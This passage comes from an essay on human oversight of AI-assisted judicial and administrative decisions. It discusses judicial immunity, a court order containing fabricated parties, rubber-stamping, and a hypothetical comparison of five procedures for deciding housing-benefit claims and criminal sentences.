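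The federal judge, Gloria Navarro, didn't need to settle that. Judges are immune from lawsuits for damages unless they clearly lacked jurisdiction or their act was not a judicial one. To decide whether an act is judicial, courts ask whether it is a normal judicial function, where it happened, whether it concerned a case before the judge, and whether the dispute arose from dealing with the judge in her official role. Navarro found that "issuing a judicial ruling is clearly a normal judicial function", as quoted in Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial* (2026). None of the four questions is about whether the judge thought about the case, so a ruling that nobody considered has the same immunity as one the judge considered carefully.

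The ruling doesn't make it lawful for judges to leave their decisions to AI. Immunity exists so that judges can decide cases without fear of losing their savings to an angry litigant, and it covers even malicious rulings. In the Reason article, Eugene Volokh points out that litigants can still appeal or ask the state to discipline the judge. The ruling also comes from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it.

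Appeals work best when the machine has left obvious mistakes. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, signed an order temporarily blocking a state law against diversity programmes. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and two defendants nobody had sued (Arrington 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). Wingate later said the order was a draft that "should have never been docketed" (The Volokh Conspiracy 2025). On 22 October 2026 an appeals court threw out his later injunction against the law and sent the case to another judge (Robinson 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*). The court complained of "falsehoods and fabrications" (Law360, *'Grave Errors'*).

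The appeals court was protecting accuracy. If the order had named the right parties and quoted real cases, perhaps nobody would have asked how much of it the judge had read. Interim guidance for the federal courts cautions judges against delegating decisions to AI, but the courts' Administrative Office said in 2025 that it didn't systematically track such incidents. As AI drafts contain fewer invented cases, appeals will expose fewer judges who sign without reading.

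European courts look more closely at what the signatory did. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the closures, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their involvement was more than symbolic. EU data protection authorities similarly say that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

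An official may have the authority and competence to reject a recommendation and still sign 60 refusals a day without using either. A regulator could test for this by secretly adding a file with an obviously wrong recommendation to every hundred she reviews and counting how often she rejects it, as long as someone corrects the planted error before it reaches a real claimant. Failure to reject these files would be much better evidence of rubber-stamping than her rate of agreement. Managers could also use the test to see when they were giving her too little time.

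### Five procedures for two decisions

A legislature can specify when people take part in a decision, not only whether they do. The timing matters, for example, in a hypothetical office that decides 10,000 housing benefit claims a year. A caseworker spends an hour on each claim and decides 92% of them correctly. The software decides 95% correctly, and its errors are independent of the caseworker's.

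The estimates for some procedures depend on further assumptions. If the caseworker decides first and then disagrees with the software, she spends another half hour on the claim and settles three quarters of these disagreements correctly. If the software decides, it wrongly refuses 250 people and wrongly pays 250. Of the people it wrongly refuses, 100 appeal, as do 200 of those it rightly refuses. A reviewer spends an hour on each appeal and is as accurate as a caseworker. If an official hears each claimant for half an hour before the software decides and records what she learns, the software's error rate falls from 5% to 4%.

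| Procedure | Staff hours | Wrong decisions | Claims a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides without AI | 10,000 | 800 | 10,000 |
| A person decides first, then sees the advice | 10,610 | 345 | 10,000 |
| Software decides, with appeal to a person | 300 | 424 | 300 |
| Software decides after a human hearing | 5,000 | 400 | 0 |
| People decide a random 5%, software decides the rest | 500 | 515 | 500 |

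The ranking depends heavily on how accurate the caseworkers are. If they were right 97% of the time, they would make 300 errors deciding without AI, fewer than under any other procedure except deciding first and then seeing the advice.

A caseworker who decides without AI can exercise moral agency in every claim, and the practice may help her keep her capacity for it. But claimants also suffer the most mistakes under this arrangement. A judge who sentences a burglar without AI can learn that the burglar's mother is dying and decide how much that should count. The burglar gets a decision from someone who has considered him, which Susienka thinks he is owed, but his sentence also depends on which judge he gets.

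Showing the advice afterwards preserves all of this and can correct mistakes, but only if people are willing to change their minds. They rarely were in the experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe. A caseworker who never changed her mind would make the same 800 errors and waste 610 hours. A judge could write down 14 months for the burglar and then see that similar burglaries usually bring six to ten months. If she had to explain why she was keeping her sentence, the burglar would have specific reasons to challenge on appeal. However, she might start choosing average sentences to avoid writing explanations.

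Letting software decide and having people hear appeals is by far the cheapest option. Claimants can still contest a refusal, and reviewers exercise moral judgement if they can decide the case afresh, but the system's designers make most of the moral choices. In the example, 158 people who were wrongly refused still end up without their benefit, mostly because they never appealed. The order of events matters more for the burglar, because if he had to start his sentence and wait four months for a judge, the appeal could come too late for his mother. A court using this procedure would have to let defendants like him stay free until a person had heard their appeals.

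Claimants can still explain themselves to a person, as Coglianese proposes, if an official holds the hearing and software makes the decision. The official exercises part of her moral agency, because she has to recognise which facts matter. But a judge could hear about the burglar's mother, carefully record what she heard, and have no say in whether he goes to prison. The burglar would probably still blame the judge for the sentence, since she is the only person he met.

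Random sampling is useful mainly to people outside the case. If the software also assessed the 500 sampled claims, it would disagree with the caseworkers on about 61, and studying those claims would show the office and the public where the software and the caseworkers were going wrong. The sample also gives some officials practice, but 500 hours is less than a third of a full-time job, so it might preserve one caseworker's skill but not a whole department's. If courts used random sampling in sentencing, a judge could sentence one of two men who burgled a house together while software sentenced the other. It would be hard to justify this to either man on the grounds that judges need practice.

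For housing benefit, the office could sensibly let software decide, give claimants an easy appeal to a person with full power to change the result, and check a small sample of decisions for mistakes. The appeals and checks would together take about 800 hours. For a prison sentence, it makes more sense for a judge to decide first and then see the software's advice, because much of the decision is about blame and mercy rather than facts that software can get right. India's draft would rule out the last three procedures for sentencing, since each lets software impose sentences that no judge has decided. EU law is more permissive, because a member state could authorise automated decisions by statute and guarantee human intervention.

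### Delay and error

The obvious objection to protecting officials' moral agency is that people have to wait longer for decisions. If the invented office could decide only 8,000 of its 10,000 claims each year, 6,000 people would be waiting after three years, which is nine months' work. Knowing that a person will eventually read her file won't comfort a woman who is behind with her rent. *Fifty-Seven Million Cases* (rawveg, 2026) puts the backlog in India's courts at more than 56 million cases. About three quarters of India's prisoners are awaiting trial. If software could decide their cases quickly and well, insisting on a human judge could keep innocent people in prison for longer.

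One reply is that courts can speed up work that doesn't involve deciding. India's draft allows AI to help with scheduling, transcription and research. Courts would have to presume in favour of tools that reduce delay, and give written reasons for refusing to permit one. This would help, but probably not enough for a backlog of that size, given that JudgeGPT brought only a modest gain in Pakistan.

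A second possibility is to let software approve claims but not refuse them. If it approved 7,000 of the office's claims and sent the other 3,000 to caseworkers, most claimants would get an immediate answer and nobody would lose a benefit without a person's judgement. Caseworkers would spend 3,000 hours on claims instead of 10,000. The public would have to accept some wrongful payments, and caseworkers would see only claims the software had not approved, which might make them more suspicious. Courts could similarly let software grant bail to people accused of minor offences, while only a judge could detain them.

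Governments could also let claimants accept the software's quick decision or, if they distrust it, wait for a caseworker's. This would be fair only if the human decision came reasonably soon, because someone who can't pay her rent hardly has a choice between an answer in a day and one in nine months. Prompt human decisions would be cheap in the invented office, since 2,000 extra hours a year is little more than one additional caseworker's work. They would be far more expensive in India's courts, where new judges also need courtrooms and years of legal experience.

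The complaint about error depends more on circumstances than the complaint about delay does. It is strong if the software is more accurate on the office's own claims, which the office can check before it decides. It is weaker in sentencing, which is not only a question of fact, but delay does measurable harm there too. A man who spends ten months in custody waiting for a judge to impose a six-month sentence has been held four months too long. A court can prevent that without software by releasing him once he has been in custody as long as any sentence he is likely to receive.
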